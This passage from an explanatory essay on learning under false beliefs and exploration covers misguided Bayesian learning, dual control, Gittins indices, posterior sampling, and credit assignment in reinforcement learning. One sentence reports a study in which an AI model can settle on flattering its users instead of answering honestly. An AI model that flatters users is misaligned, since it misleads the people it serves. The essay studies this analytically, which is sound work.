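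One of their examples is an instructor who wrongly believes that praise and criticism affect how students perform. A student performs, the instructor praises or criticises, and the student performs again. The two performances are independent draws from the same bell curve, but the instructor believes that students repeat their first performance, plus or minus some effect of the words. Students who did well the first time usually do less well the second time, and students who did badly usually improve, which statisticians call regression to the mean. If the instructor praises every above-average performance and criticises the rest, scores fall by an average of 0.8 standard deviations after praise and rise by an average of 0.8 after criticism.

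The instructor concludes that criticism works and begins to criticise performances that were slightly above average, even though unfair criticism harms an instructor's reputation. Suppose this harm amounts to two points for every standard deviation by which the performance exceeded the average. The instructor then settles into criticising the lowest 81 per cent of performances, and teaching more students only confirms the belief. If the instructor tossed a coin to choose between praise and criticism, the average change after each would be zero, so the instructor would find no effect even though the model was still wrong.

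*Epistemic Traps* (2026) applies the same analysis to an AI model that can either flatter its users or answer honestly. Depending on the rewards, only flattery may be stable, only honesty, or both. In some cases neither is stable, and the model keeps alternating because each behaviour produces data that make the other look better.

### The manager who blames the team

Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, study an agent that overrates its own ability and is certain of it. Everything else it learns by Bayes' rule. In one version of their model, average output is

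a + φ − L(e − φ)

where a is the agent's ability, φ is an unknown feature of its surroundings, e is its action, and L is the loss from an action that does not match φ.

A manager decides how much freedom to give a team. The best amount equals the team's quality, φ. The manager's ability and the team's quality are both 10, and each unit of mismatch reduces output by 0.8 units, so the best possible output is 20. The manager is sure their own ability is 11.

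At first the manager has the right opinion of the team and gives it the right amount of freedom, 10. They expect an output of 21 and get 20. Since the manager never doubts their own ability, they conclude that the team is worse than they thought. A team quality of 9.44 explains the result, because 11 + 9.44 − 0.8 × 0.56 = 20. The manager cuts the team's freedom to 9.44, which lowers output to 19.56. That is again less than expected, so they lower their opinion of the team again. If the manager keeps each setting long enough for the average to become clear, the sequence runs as follows:

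| Setting | Freedom given | Average output | Team quality the manager infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10.00 | 20.00 | 9.44 |
| 2nd | 9.44 | 19.56 | 8.95 |
| 3rd | 8.95 | 19.16 | 8.51 |
| 4th | 8.51 | 18.81 | 8.12 |
| 11th | 6.54 | 17.23 | 6.37 |
| Limit | 5.00 | 16.00 | 5.00 |

At the limit, the manager expects 11 + 5 = 16 and gets 16, so they have no reason to change anything. An error of one unit about their own ability has reduced output by four units. If the manager had been unable to change the team's freedom, their opinion of the team would have stopped falling at 9.44 and output would have stayed at 20. For smooth loss functions, Heidhues and colleagues prove that being able to adjust the action makes the final belief worse when the agent starts at or near the best action. Under further conditions, they prove that beliefs converge to the limit with probability 1 when the agent updates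 after every outcome.

The manager's opinion of the team and the output both fall further when mistakes do more damage. If each unit of mismatch lowers output by 0.9 instead of 0.8, the opinion falls to 0 and output to 11. If each unit lowers output by only 0.5, the opinion falls to 8 and output to 19. When mistakes do more damage, the manager is more disappointed after each one and attributes all of the disappointment to the team.

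Underrating oneself does much less harm. A manager who believes their ability is 9 expects an output of 19 but at first gets 20, and concludes that the team's quality is 15. They raise the team's freedom to 15, and output drops to 16. That disappointing result lowers their estimate of the team's quality to 10.56, where it stays, with an output of 19.56. In this model, the loss from underconfidence never exceeds the amount by which the manager underrates their ability.

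The overconfident manager could discover the mistake by trying a different level of freedom. At a freedom of 5, they predict the output correctly, but they predict that a freedom of 10 would yield 11 + 5 − 0.8 × 5 = 12, when it would yield 20. The manager never sees this because they have no reason to go back to 10. Heidhues and colleagues show that, even with unlimited data, such an agent can compare the random errors in all its past results with the distribution it expects and find nothing wrong.

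An overconfident manager would still choose the best action if output depended only on the action and on the sum of ability and team quality, because the manager would underrate the team but estimate the sum correctly. The theory also has some laboratory support. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* reports that letting biased people experiment and gather new information did not help them and sometimes made things worse.

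### When several explanations fit equally well

Data from a single action often fit more than one explanation. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, works out which one a Bayesian comes to believe. In Jin's main example, a worker has ability q and circumstances c, both between 0 and 1, and two measures of success that average

q(c − d) and q(q − c)

where d is a fixed threshold. Both averages turn out to be zero. This could be because the worker has no ability (q = 0), whatever the circumstances, or because ability and circumstances both happen to equal d.

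Both explanations fit perfectly, but self-blame (q = 0) has more hypotheses near it that fit almost as well. After t observations, hypotheses within a distance of about 1/√t of a perfect fit are still plausible. Those near q = 0 form a strip whose area shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, while those near the single point where q = c = d form a disc whose area shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The odds in favour of self-blame therefore grow roughly as √t, so a hundred times as much data makes them about ten times as high. Any smooth prior that gives weight to every possibility changes these odds only by a constant factor. If small departures from the threshold affected the results little enough, the disc would shrink more slowly than the strip, and the worker would come to blame circumstances instead.

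Jin also describes an underconfident agent that has several decisions to make and does not know how much mistakes reduce its output. If it gets every decision right, small changes make no difference to its output, which could mean either that the decisions are exactly right or that they do not matter. The first explanation requires one coincidence per decision and the second requires only one in total, so with three or more decisions, the agent comes to believe that they do not matter. It then goes back to a default that takes no effort, where its results give it no reason to change its mind.

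### A correct model is not enough

The manager fails because a false certainty rules out the truth. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, show that an agent can fail to learn the effect of its action even without one. In their main example, a firm's sales are

y = α + βx + noise

where x is the amount of advertising, α is what the firm would sell without it, and β is the effect of each unit. The firm knows that this equation is correct and learns both α and β by Bayes' rule. Advertising costs x²/2, so the most profitable amount equals β, and the firm always sets x to its current estimate of β.

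To separate α from β, the firm has to vary x. Each new observation increases the precision of its estimate of β by roughly (x − x̄)², where x̄ is the average of its past choices, and moves the estimate in proportion to x − x̄. When the firm chooses an amount close to its past average, it learns little about β, so its estimate barely moves and its next choice is again close to the average. Kaji and colleagues prove that the total information about β stays finite, and that for almost all true values of α and β, the firm ends up with a wrong estimate of β with probability 1.

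For example, suppose α and β are both 10. A firm that believes the baseline is 26 and the effect is 8 buys 8 units of advertising. It expects sales of 26 + 8 × 8 = 90. Its actual sales also average 90, because 10 + 10 × 8 = 90. In a simulation of 2,000 firms that differed only in luck and all began with the correct values as their best guess, 56 per cent ended up overrating their baseline and underrating advertising, and 44 per cent made the opposite error.

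These firms think only about the current period. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) proves that valuing future learning is not enough for an agent to learn β if it gives any less weight to later rewards than to present ones. The agent experiments at first, but as its beliefs become more precise, further experiments are worth too little for it to keep up the variation it needs. Only an infinitely patient agent has reason to continue until it knows β. The result covers agents that learn only from their own choices. Mandatory experiments, outside data or natural variation in x could change it.

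## When is it worth acting just to find out what an action does?

To learn more, the advertising firm would have to buy an amount that looks worse than the one it prefers and accept a loss. Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on what the agent could learn and how many decisions it has left.

### Two tries

Suppose an agent has two tries and two options. It knows that one option pays a reward with probability 0.55. It knows nothing about the other and considers every probability of reward equally plausible, so it predicts a reward with probability 0.5. With only one try, it should take the known option. With two, staying with the known option brings 1.10 rewards on average, while starting with the unknown option brings

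0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.108

The first term is the expected reward from the first try. If that try yields a reward, Beta updating raises the agent's estimate to 2/3, and the agent stays with the unknown option. If it doesn't, the estimate falls to 1/3 and the agent returns to the known option.

Trying the unknown option first lowers the expected reward of that try by 0.05. In the half of cases where it succeeds, the second try has an expected reward of 0.667 instead of 0.55, which adds 0.058 on average. In the other half, the agent goes back to the option with an expected reward of 0.55 and loses nothing more. The gain comes from being able to switch, so information has value to this agent only if some result would change what it does next. An agent that had to use the unknown option for both tries would expect a total of only 1.0, because its estimates of 2/3 after a success and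 1/3 after a failure average out to the original 0.5.

The margin is small. If the known option yielded more than 0.556, the unknown one would not be worth trying. With three tries, the break-even point rises to 0.59 because the agent can use a good discovery twice.

### Dual control

In 1960 and 1961, the control theorist A. A. Feldbaum gave the name "dual control" to problems in which each action both moves a system and reveals how the system responds. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difficulty with an example that reduces to

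x′ = x + bu + noise

Here x might be a boat's distance from its course, and u is the size of the correction. The agent tries to keep x² small. It does not know the gain b, which is how much one unit of u changes x. Its belief about b is a bell curve with mean b̂ and variance σ².

If the agent knew b, the action −x/b would cancel the error exactly. A certainty-equivalent agent treats its estimate as the truth and chooses u = −x/b̂. A cautious agent allows for its uncertainty by minimising the expected squared distance after the action, where w is the variance of the noise:

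E[x′²] = (x + b̂u)² + σ²u² + w

The middle term grows with the action because a larger action magnifies any error in b̂. The sum is smallest where its derivative is zero:

2b̂(x + b̂u) + 2σ²u = 0, so u = −x b̂ / (b̂² + σ²)

With x = 10 and b̂, σ² and w all equal to 1, the certainty-equivalent action is −10. Its expected squared distance is 101, the same as for doing nothing. The cautious action is −5, which gives 51.

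The size of the action also determines how much the agent learns. It can divide the change in the state by u to get (x′ − x)/u = b + noise/u, a measurement of b whose error has variance w/u². Precision, which is one divided by the variance, adds up over independent measurements:

1/σ′² = 1/σ² + u²/w

Doubling the action therefore quadruples the information. In the example, doing nothing leaves the precision at 1, an action of −5 raises it to 26, and an action of −10 raises it to 101.

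Caution can therefore stop learning. If σ² is very large compared with b̂², the cautious action is close to zero and reveals almost nothing about b, so the next action is just as small. Control engineers call this the turn-off phenomenon. *A Continuous Time Formulation of Stochastic Dual Control* (Péron, Baker and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that does not know whether its action raises or lowers the state. If the agent gives the two possibilities equal odds, b̂ is zero and the cautious action is exactly zero, so a purely cautious agent would never act, however far the state drifted.

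When only one step remains, the cautious action is best, because the agent has no later decision in which to use what it learns. Probing can be worthwhile only when at least two steps remain. Suppose b is +1 or −1 with equal odds, x starts at 3, the noise has variance 1, and actions carry no penalty. A cautious agent does nothing twice, and the two squared distances average 10 and 11. If it instead pushes by 2 in either direction, the first squared distance rises to an average of 14, because the push is equally likely to help or harm. But the agent can then usually tell which sign b has, and its second action reduces the squared distance to about 1.6. The total falls from 21 to 15.6. Klenske and Hennig likewise find in their two-step example that the expected cost is lowest at actions on either side of zero.

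### How much probing can save

In the boat example, the agent sees the state but does not know its gain. *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studies the reverse case, where the agent knows what its actions do but cannot see the state. The agent gets a noisy sensor reading whose signal is proportional to the action times the state, so a weak action gives a weak signal.

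The comparison covers three controllers. The open-loop controller fixes all its actions in advance and ignores the readings. The certainty-equivalent controller acts as if its estimate of the state were exact. The probing controller usually does the same, but sometimes adds an extra push to get a clearer reading.

Certainty equivalence can fail here in much the same way as caution does in the boat example. When the estimate is near zero, the controller acts weakly and the reading is mostly noise. The estimate then tends to shrink further towards zero, and the controller ends up behaving like the open-loop one. Whether this happens depends on q, a measure of how strongly the information from the controller's own actions feeds back into its later estimates. Maynard-Zhang and colleagues prove the following results, with four thresholds in increasing order:

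| Value of q | Certainty-equivalent control's saving over open-loop control | Best possible saving over open-loop control |
|---|---|---|
| Below q₁ | Stays below a fixed limit | Stays below a fixed limit |
| Between q₂ and q₃ | Stays below a fixed limit | Grows in proportion to time |
| Above q₄ | Grows in proportion to time | Grows in proportion to time |

For example, suppose 90 per cent of any deviation remains after a step without control, and 50 per cent after a step of fully informed control. Their formulas then give q₂ = 0.13, q₃ = 0.75 and q₄ = 3.3, so over a wide range an agent needs to probe to get a lasting benefit from its sensor.

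The probing controller pushes only if its estimate is close to zero, its uncertainty is close to the maximum and it has not pushed recently. A push often moves the estimate away from zero, after which ordinary actions are informative for a while. In simulations, probing began to beat open-loop control around q₂, and for large q it did about as well as certainty-equivalent control. The proofs cover only systems with a single state variable. If the sensor worked equally well whatever the agent did, certainty-equivalent control would be optimal and probing would have no value.

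### Beliefs as part of the state

All these problems become ordinary planning problems if the agent treats its own beliefs as part of the state, as the fully Bayesian agent did earlier. *A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Planning* (Ross, Pineau and colleagues, 2011) describes this construction, called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. Its Bellman equation, which defines the best achievable value, is the equation already given for V(s, b), the value of physical state s with belief b. If the rewards are unknown too, b also includes the agent's beliefs about them.

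The agent knows this larger process fully, because it can calculate how likely each result is on its present beliefs and how that result would change its counts. The equation also needs no separate bonus for exploring. In the sum for the unknown option, the second try's values of 2/3 and 0.55 already included the benefit of exploring.

Planning over beliefs is difficult because there are so many possible beliefs. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues count |S|ᵗ reachable combinations of state and counts after t steps, where |S| is the number of physical states. With ten states and 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ combinations. Péron and colleagues note that such problems are PSPACE-complete, meaning they are among the hardest that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.

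One shortcut is to score each action by its expected reward plus the average amount the agent would gain from learning the action's true value. For the unknown option in the first example, this gain is 0.10, which brings the score to 0.60. That beats 0.55, so the agent tries the option. But the shortcut assumes that a single try reveals everything, and it recommends the same action even when no later try remains.

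### The Gittins index

The mathematician John Gittins found an exact solution for bandit problems. It rests on the question of how good a sure thing would have to be to match an uncertain option. For the unknown option with two tries left, the answer was 0.556. When the agent discounts later rewards, the corresponding figure is the option's Gittins index:

G = max over stopping rules of E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] / E[Σ γᵗ]

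Both sums cover the tries made before stopping, so G is the best average reward per discounted try. With γ = 0.9 and a uniform prior, trying the option until its first failure gives 1.73/2.56 = 0.68. The best stopping rule gives about 0.70, so the agent should prefer the unknown option even to one it knows will succeed 69 per cent of the time.

Gittins proved that always choosing the option with the highest index is optimal. This greatly reduces the computation, because the agent can work out each option's index separately. Ten options that each either succeed or fail have more than 10²¹ possible combinations of success and failure counts within 100 tries, but a single option has only about 5,000.

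*The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) uses boxes to show why looking one step ahead is not enough. An agent has opened a box containing 10 and can open two more for a fee of 1 each. Box A contains 14 with probability 1/2, box B contains 18 with probability 1/5, and otherwise they are empty. The agent can keep the contents of only one box. Opening A and then stopping gains 1 on average, compared with 0.6 for B, so an agent that looks one step ahead starts with A. If it then opens B whenever A is empty, it ends with 11.3 on average after fees. Starting with B and opening A if B is empty gives 11.4. A box's index is the amount the agent would already need to have for opening that box to gain nothing on average. The index is 12 for A and 13 for B, and opening the box with the higher index first gives the better result. The loss from starting with A is only 0.1 here, but in other cases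 looking one step ahead can lead to an arbitrarily large loss.

The index is optimal only if the options are independent and each option stays as it is while the agent tries another. It also stops being optimal if the agent can take a box without looking inside first. Most Bayes-adaptive problems don't meet these conditions, because an action usually changes which states the agent can reach next.

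### Planning with sampled worlds

For larger problems, *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) approximates the Bellman equation by simulation, using a method called Bayes-adaptive Monte Carlo planning (BAMCP). Before each real action, the agent draws an environment from its posterior and simulates a run in it. It records the run in a tree whose branches are sequences of actions and results, and includes the simulated return in the average for every action along the way. It repeats this with new draws, favouring actions that have high averages or that it has tried only a few times. When time runs out, it takes the real action with the highest average.

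The agent saves most of the computation by never applying Bayes' rule within a simulated run. It doesn't need to, because runs in environments that make a result likely reach that result's branch more often. If the agent simulates one try of the unknown option many times, drawing the probability of reward uniformly each time, about half the runs are rewarded. The average probability of reward among those runs is 2/3, as Bayes' rule would give.

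Guez and colleagues prove that with enough simulations the method comes as close as desired to the Bayes-optimal policy, the one that maximises expected return under the agent's prior. In a standard test maze, it earned an average reward of 965, against 818 for the next best result they list. On an easier task it was barely ahead, at 388 against 386.

Posterior sampling is simpler because it does no planning about future beliefs. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, analyse the version for problems with many steps, known as PSRL:

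1. Start with a prior over possible environments.
2. At the beginning of each episode, draw one environment at random from the current posterior.
3. Calculate the policy that would be best if this were the real environment.
4. Follow that policy until the episode ends.
5. Update the posterior on everything that happened, and go back to line 2.

In a bandit problem, an episode is a single try, and the procedure is called Thompson sampling. The agent chooses each option with a probability equal to the probability that it is the best one. In the earlier example, with six rewards from eight presses and four from eight waits, it would press 83 per cent of the time. An agent whose only press failed and whose only wait was rewarded would still press one time in six, so it would not get stuck on waiting as a greedy agent would. In longer problems, keeping to one sampled environment for a whole episode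 lets the agent follow a plan of several steps to reach a distant state. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes a version in which language models do the sampling, planning and updating.

The procedure works because the sampled environment and the real one have the same probability distribution, given the evidence so far. So, on average, the return the agent expects in the sampled environment equals the best return possible in the real one. Any regret then appears as a difference between the return the agent predicted and the return it got, and the agent learns from that difference. Osband and colleagues prove that expected regret over T steps is at most about τS√(AT), where τ is the length of an episode and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*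 (2016) lowers this bound to τ√(SAT). Both bounds only double when the number of steps quadruples, so the expected regret per step shrinks towards zero.

These limits are averages over the prior, so the agent may still learn slowly in some environments, as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out. Drawing from the posterior can also be difficult for general priors, as *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

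Posterior sampling is not Bayes-optimal, because it ignores how many decisions remain. In the example with two tries, it would choose the unknown option 45 per cent of the time on the first try, and would still experiment on the last, when information can no longer help. Its expected total is 1.074, less than the 1.10 from never experimenting. For longer runs of a two-armed bandit, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues cite a proof that it picks the worse arm at most twice as often, on average, as the best possible policy.

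An agent that uses posterior sampling never gives up reward purely for information, because it samples one environment from its beliefs and follows the best policy for that environment. Suppose it could give up one reward to read a label that identifies the better of two buttons. In any sampled environment, the agent already knows which button is better, so the best policy never includes reading the label. A Bayes-adaptive agent would read it if there were enough presses left to make up for the lost reward.

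### Never finding out

A greedy Bayesian agent updates its beliefs correctly but always takes the action with the highest estimated value. With the options from the first example, it would choose the known one every time. Its estimate of the unknown option would never change, even though that option has a 45 per cent chance of being better. Economists and statisticians call this incomplete learning.

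A greedy agent, which always takes the option with the higher estimated reward, may never try the other option, even if both start out uncertain. Suppose the agent's prior estimates are 0.6 and 0.5, and the two options are independent. It takes the first and will try the second only if its estimate for the first falls to 0.5 or below. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) sketches why the estimate may never fall that far. On the agent's own beliefs, the expected change in its estimate is always zero, so the estimate must still average 0.6 at whatever point the agent switches or its tries run out. If the agent always switched eventually, the average would be at most 0.5. Since an estimate cannot exceed 1, the average can be 0.6 only if the agent stays with the first option in at least a fifth of cases. *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) proves that if both priors allow every probability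 of reward, the greedy agent's expected regret grows in proportion to the number of tries.

*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) cites results showing that greedy agents can fail with substantial probability even if they begin with many samples of each option. It also describes a case that favours greedy agents, in which they see new information before each choice and the rewards depend on that information in a simple way. For example, a shop whose customers differ enough may test different products without planning to.

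In simulations, *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) finds that for some numbers of options and tries, greedy choice beats UCB, a standard method that adds a bonus to the estimates of rarely tried options. UCB does better when there are many tries.

Even a Bayes-optimal agent can stop learning too early to find the better option. With γ = 0.9, the unknown option's index of 0.70 makes it worth trying, but a single failure lowers the index to about 0.50. The agent then returns permanently to the option that yields 0.55, although there is still a 20 per cent chance that the other is better. Stopping is the right decision given the agent's beliefs, because it expects another try to lose more reward than it gains. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) traces such results back to the economist Michael Rothschild in 1974 and stresses that they depend on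 discounting. Without discounting, the Gittins rule leads to complete learning, which agrees with what Kaji and colleagues found for their infinitely patient firm.

### Experiments that cannot be undone

In the cases so far, a bad result has lost the agent no more than a reward or two, but some actions also remove the chance to try anything else. Loxley (2025), in *An Optimal Policy for Learning Controllable Dynamics by Exploration*, considers an agent exploring a maze with traps it cannot escape. The agent's only reward is information about how its actions work. It learns something by entering a trap, but can then no longer explore the rest of the maze.

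Loxley's solution rules out actions that lead into a trap until a certain time, and otherwise chooses whichever action is expected to give the most information at that moment. In a small example with two states, two actions and 20 steps, an agent following the best policy tests the safe action in the first state for six steps. On the seventh, it takes the action that leads to the second state, where it stays and tests both actions.

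An agent that wants rewards may have reason to risk an untried action earlier. Suppose waiting gives a reward of 0.5 per moment, and an untried button has a 10 per cent chance of permanently breaking the dispenser on the first press. If the dispenser doesn't break then, the button is safe and gives 0.7 per moment. Pressing yields an average of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 per moment, which is more than 0.5, so the agent should press at once. Delaying would reduce the reward it could lose from a breakage, but also the time it has to benefit from a working button.

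If the chance of breakage is 50 per cent, pressing is worth only 0.35 and a Bayes-optimal agent never presses. An agent that uses posterior sampling (PSRL) presses as soon as it samples an environment in which the button is safe. Waiting gives it no evidence about the button, so it has the same 50 per cent chance of pressing in each episode and sooner or later does. The regret bounds for PSRL assume that the environment resets at the start of each episode. If nobody repairs the dispenser between episodes, half of these agents will eventually break it and get no more rewards.

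## How does reinforcement learning work out which actions earned the reward?

The planning agents in the last section assigned a probability to every environment they thought possible. Most reinforcement learning agents store much less. A model-free agent stores a value for each action, or only a rule for choosing actions, and changes it a little after each reward. It can learn to prefer actions that earn more reward without learning what effects those actions have.

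### Learning from surprises

Suppose an agent has an estimate V(s) of the return it can expect from each state. It acts in state s, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′. It can now make a better estimate of what s was worth, by adding the reward to the discounted value of the new state. The temporal-difference error is the gap between the new estimate and the old one:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

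If δ is positive, things went better than the agent expected. The agent adds αδ to V(s), where the learning rate α is a small fraction such as 0.1. It can do this after every step because it uses V(s′) as an estimate of all the rewards still to come.

Q-learning, the best-known method of this kind, does the same for actions:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state s′, so the agent values s′ as if it would take the best action it knows from then on, even when it is about to try a different one.

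If only the present reward counts (γ = 0), these updates move Q(press) towards 0.7 and Q(wait) towards 0.5, so the difference between them moves towards ΔP. But with α fixed at 0.1, each estimate keeps fluctuating, with a standard deviation of about 0.11. If the agent continues to try both actions, it ranks waiting above pressing about one time in ten, however long it has been learning.

A learning rate that shrinks over time removes the fluctuation, but the agent still has only a single number for each action. A Q-value of 0.7 is the same number after ten presses as after ten thousand, whereas the standard deviation of a Bayesian agent's posterior would fall from about 0.13 to 0.005. Without a measure of uncertainty, a Q-learner cannot tell whether another try is worthwhile or use posterior sampling, so it usually explores by acting at random some of the time. Model-free methods can still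 measure uncertainty, and *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) points to Bayesian ones that can learn Bayes-optimal policies.

### Adjusting the policy directly

An agent can also do without action values and change its policy directly. The computer scientist Ronald Williams published the basic method, REINFORCE, in 1992. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, give the rule as

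∇E[G] = E[ Σ γᵗ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) (Gₜ − V(sₜ)) ]

The left side is the gradient of the expected return, the direction of change in the policy's parameters that increases expected return fastest. On the right side, ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction that makes the chosen action more probable. The agent moves the parameters in that direction if the return Gₜ from step t onward exceeds the baseline V(sₜ), and in the opposite direction if it falls short.

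For the button, one parameter θ is enough. Let the agent press with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so that raising θ makes pressing more likely. The derivative of log p is 1 − p, and the derivative of log(1 − p) is −p. With any fixed baseline b, the expected gradient is

p(1 − p)(0.7 − b) − (1 − p)p(0.5 − b) = p(1 − p)(0.7 − 0.5) = p(1 − p)ΔP

At p = 0.5, the expected gradient is 0.05. The agent follows the contingency without representing it, because it needs to store only θ, which contains neither reward rate. Waits provide the comparison, since a reward after a wait lowers θ and a reward after a press raises it. The free rewards therefore cancel out on average. If the rate of free rewards rose to 0.9, the expected gradient would immediately become −0.05, and the agent would begin to press less.

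The result is a causal effect because the agent draws each action at random from its policy. Given the state, nothing hidden can influence both the choice of action and the reward, so the trials form a randomised experiment. The experiment is less informative when the agent nearly always takes the same action. At p = 0.99 or p = 0.01, the expected gradient is about 0.002, a twenty-fifth of its size at p = 0.5. An agent whose early bad luck has driven p down to 0.01 will therefore recover slowly.

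The baseline cancels out of the average, but it makes each update less noisy. These are the changes for an agent that presses half the time:

| Result | Probability | Change without a baseline | Change with a baseline of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press, reward | 0.35 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Press, no reward | 0.15 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Wait, reward | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Wait, no reward | 0.25 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Average | | +0.05 | +0.05 |

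The agent needs about 240 trials without the baseline, and about 90 with it, before the average change is two standard errors above zero.

### When rewards are late or noisy

The button pays at once or not at all. In a longer task, the reward may arrive many steps after the action that earned it, and temporal-difference learning then passes credit back slowly. Suppose an agent always goes through three states in turn and gets a reward of 1 on leaving the third. With γ = 1 and α = 0.5, its estimates grow as follows:

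| After episode | First state | Second state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

All three states are worth 1, but the estimated value of the first does not change until the third episode, because credit moves back one state per episode. In a task with 100 steps, the first state's estimate would not change until the hundredth episode.

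REINFORCE has no such delay, since it credits each action with all the rewards that come after it. Mesnard and colleagues liken this to the fallacy of assuming that whatever follows an event was caused by it. These errors average out, but that can take an enormous number of episodes. Suppose the agent has one chance to press the button, followed by 100 unrelated rewards that each vary randomly with a standard deviation of 3. The expected gradient is still 0.05, but the agent now needs about 360,000 episodes instead of 90 to detect it.

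Many algorithms compromise by estimating the advantage, the difference Q(s,a) − V(s) between an action's value and the policy's average. If V is accurate, the temporal-difference error after an action equals that action's advantage on average. It is also much less noisy than the full return, because it contains only one reward. When V is inaccurate, though, the error is biased. An agent can balance noise against bias by adding up later errors with decreasing weights:

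δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

The sum includes only the first error when λ = 0 and equals the full return minus the baseline when λ = 1. PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, combines this estimate with an objective that gives no further gain once a round of updates has changed an action's probability by more than a set limit, often about 20 per cent.

When λ is below 1, the later an error comes after an action, the less it counts towards that action's credit. In *Towards Causal Credit Assignment*, Schubert (2022) argues that closeness in time is a poor guide to responsibility. If a reward requires every action in a long sequence, they all deserve equal credit. If a single mistake near the end ruins the result, the agent also assigns blame to the correct actions before it, which slows its learning.

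### Taking luck out with hindsight

An agent often learns only afterwards how lucky it was. Mesnard and colleagues describe Alice, who joins a football game with children she has never met. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan is a strong player and scores the winning goal. REINFORCE would make everything Alice did more likely. An ordinary baseline doesn't help much, because before the game Alice had to assume that Megan was average and that the chance of winning was about one half. If Alice includes Megan's skill in the baseline after the game, the baseline rises to nearly 1, and she learns almost nothing about her own play from the win.

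The rule stays the same except that the baseline becomes V(s, Φ), where Φ is information from later in the episode. Mesnard and colleagues prove that this leaves the average gradient unchanged if Φ is independent of the agent's action in that state. The variance of the estimated advantage then stays the same or falls.

Correcting for luck can greatly reduce the number of trials an agent needs. Suppose a coin toss adds 10 to the button's reward half the time, whatever the agent does. With an ordinary baseline, the agent can subtract only the average reward, 5.6, so the toss still shifts each result up or down by 5. The agent would need about 10,000 trials to detect the effect of pressing. If it learns the result of the toss afterwards, it can subtract 10.6 when the toss added 10 and 0.6 when it didn't, and about 90 trials are enough again.

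Without the independence condition, the method can fail completely. If Φ revealed both the action and the reward, the baseline would match every return exactly, so the estimated advantage would always be zero and the agent would learn as if its actions had no effect. Mesnard and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness. To prevent it, they train one network to predict the action from Φ, and penalise the network that produces Φ whenever those predictions are better than predictions from the policy alone.

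One test of the hindsight method used a small world with three rooms. The agent can pick up a key in the first room, collect ten apples in the second and use the key to open a door in the third. Opening the door gives a reward of 1, and picking up the key gives none. In the harder version, the apples in an episode are either all worth 1 or all worth 10, so an agent that collects them all gets either 10 or 100. This variation makes the single point for opening the door hard to detect. A standard method that learns both a policy and a value function needed about three billion steps to reach an 80 per cent chance of opening the door, while the hindsight method learned the task quickly and consistently. Both methods solved the task when every apple was worth 1.

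In a simpler task with almost no noise, the hindsight method did worse than the ordinary policy gradient. Its Φ still contained some information about the action, so the method attributed part of the reward to luck even though the agent had earned all of it.

Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed hindsight credit assignment in 2019. The method starts from an outcome and estimates how likely the agent is to have chosen each action, so it can credit actions that the agent did not take. But the estimates depend on the agent's policy as well as its environment, and Schubert found that they lagged behind changes in the policy.

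### Replaying an episode with other choices

A more direct way to find out what an action contributed is to run the episode again without it. Li and colleagues do this in a simulator by recording an episode, picking some of its steps at random, and replaying it with the actions at those steps resampled from the agent's policy. They then subtract the replay's return from the original's. The replay reuses the recorded random outcomes where its states and actions match the record, so their effects cancel in the subtraction, and it draws new outcomes where they differ.

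The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain, can divide the difference between an episode's reward and the policy's expected reward among the actions. Each action's share is its average contribution over all the orders in which the actions could be replaced. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 only if two actions in a row are both right, and its policy gets each right half the time. In an episode where both were right, redrawing either action alone from the policy lowers the expected reward from 1 to 0.5, and redrawing both lowers it to 0.25. Each action contributes 0.5 if it is replaced first and 0.25 if it is replaced second, so its share is 0.375. The advantages also add up to 0.75, but they are 0.25 for the first action and 0.5 for the second, although the reward needed both.

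If the agent presses the button half the time, the method gives a rewarded press a credit of 0.25 and an unrewarded press a credit of −0.25. Over many presses the credits average 0.1, which equals the advantage. The individual credits depend on the assumption that when a replay changes the action, the new reward is independent of the recorded one. This implies that for half of the rewarded presses, the agent would have received no reward if it had not pressed, although the button's two reward rates allow any share from 2/7 to 5/7. A different assumption would change the credit for particular presses but not the average. Li and colleagues prove that the best policy is the same under these credits as under the original rewards.

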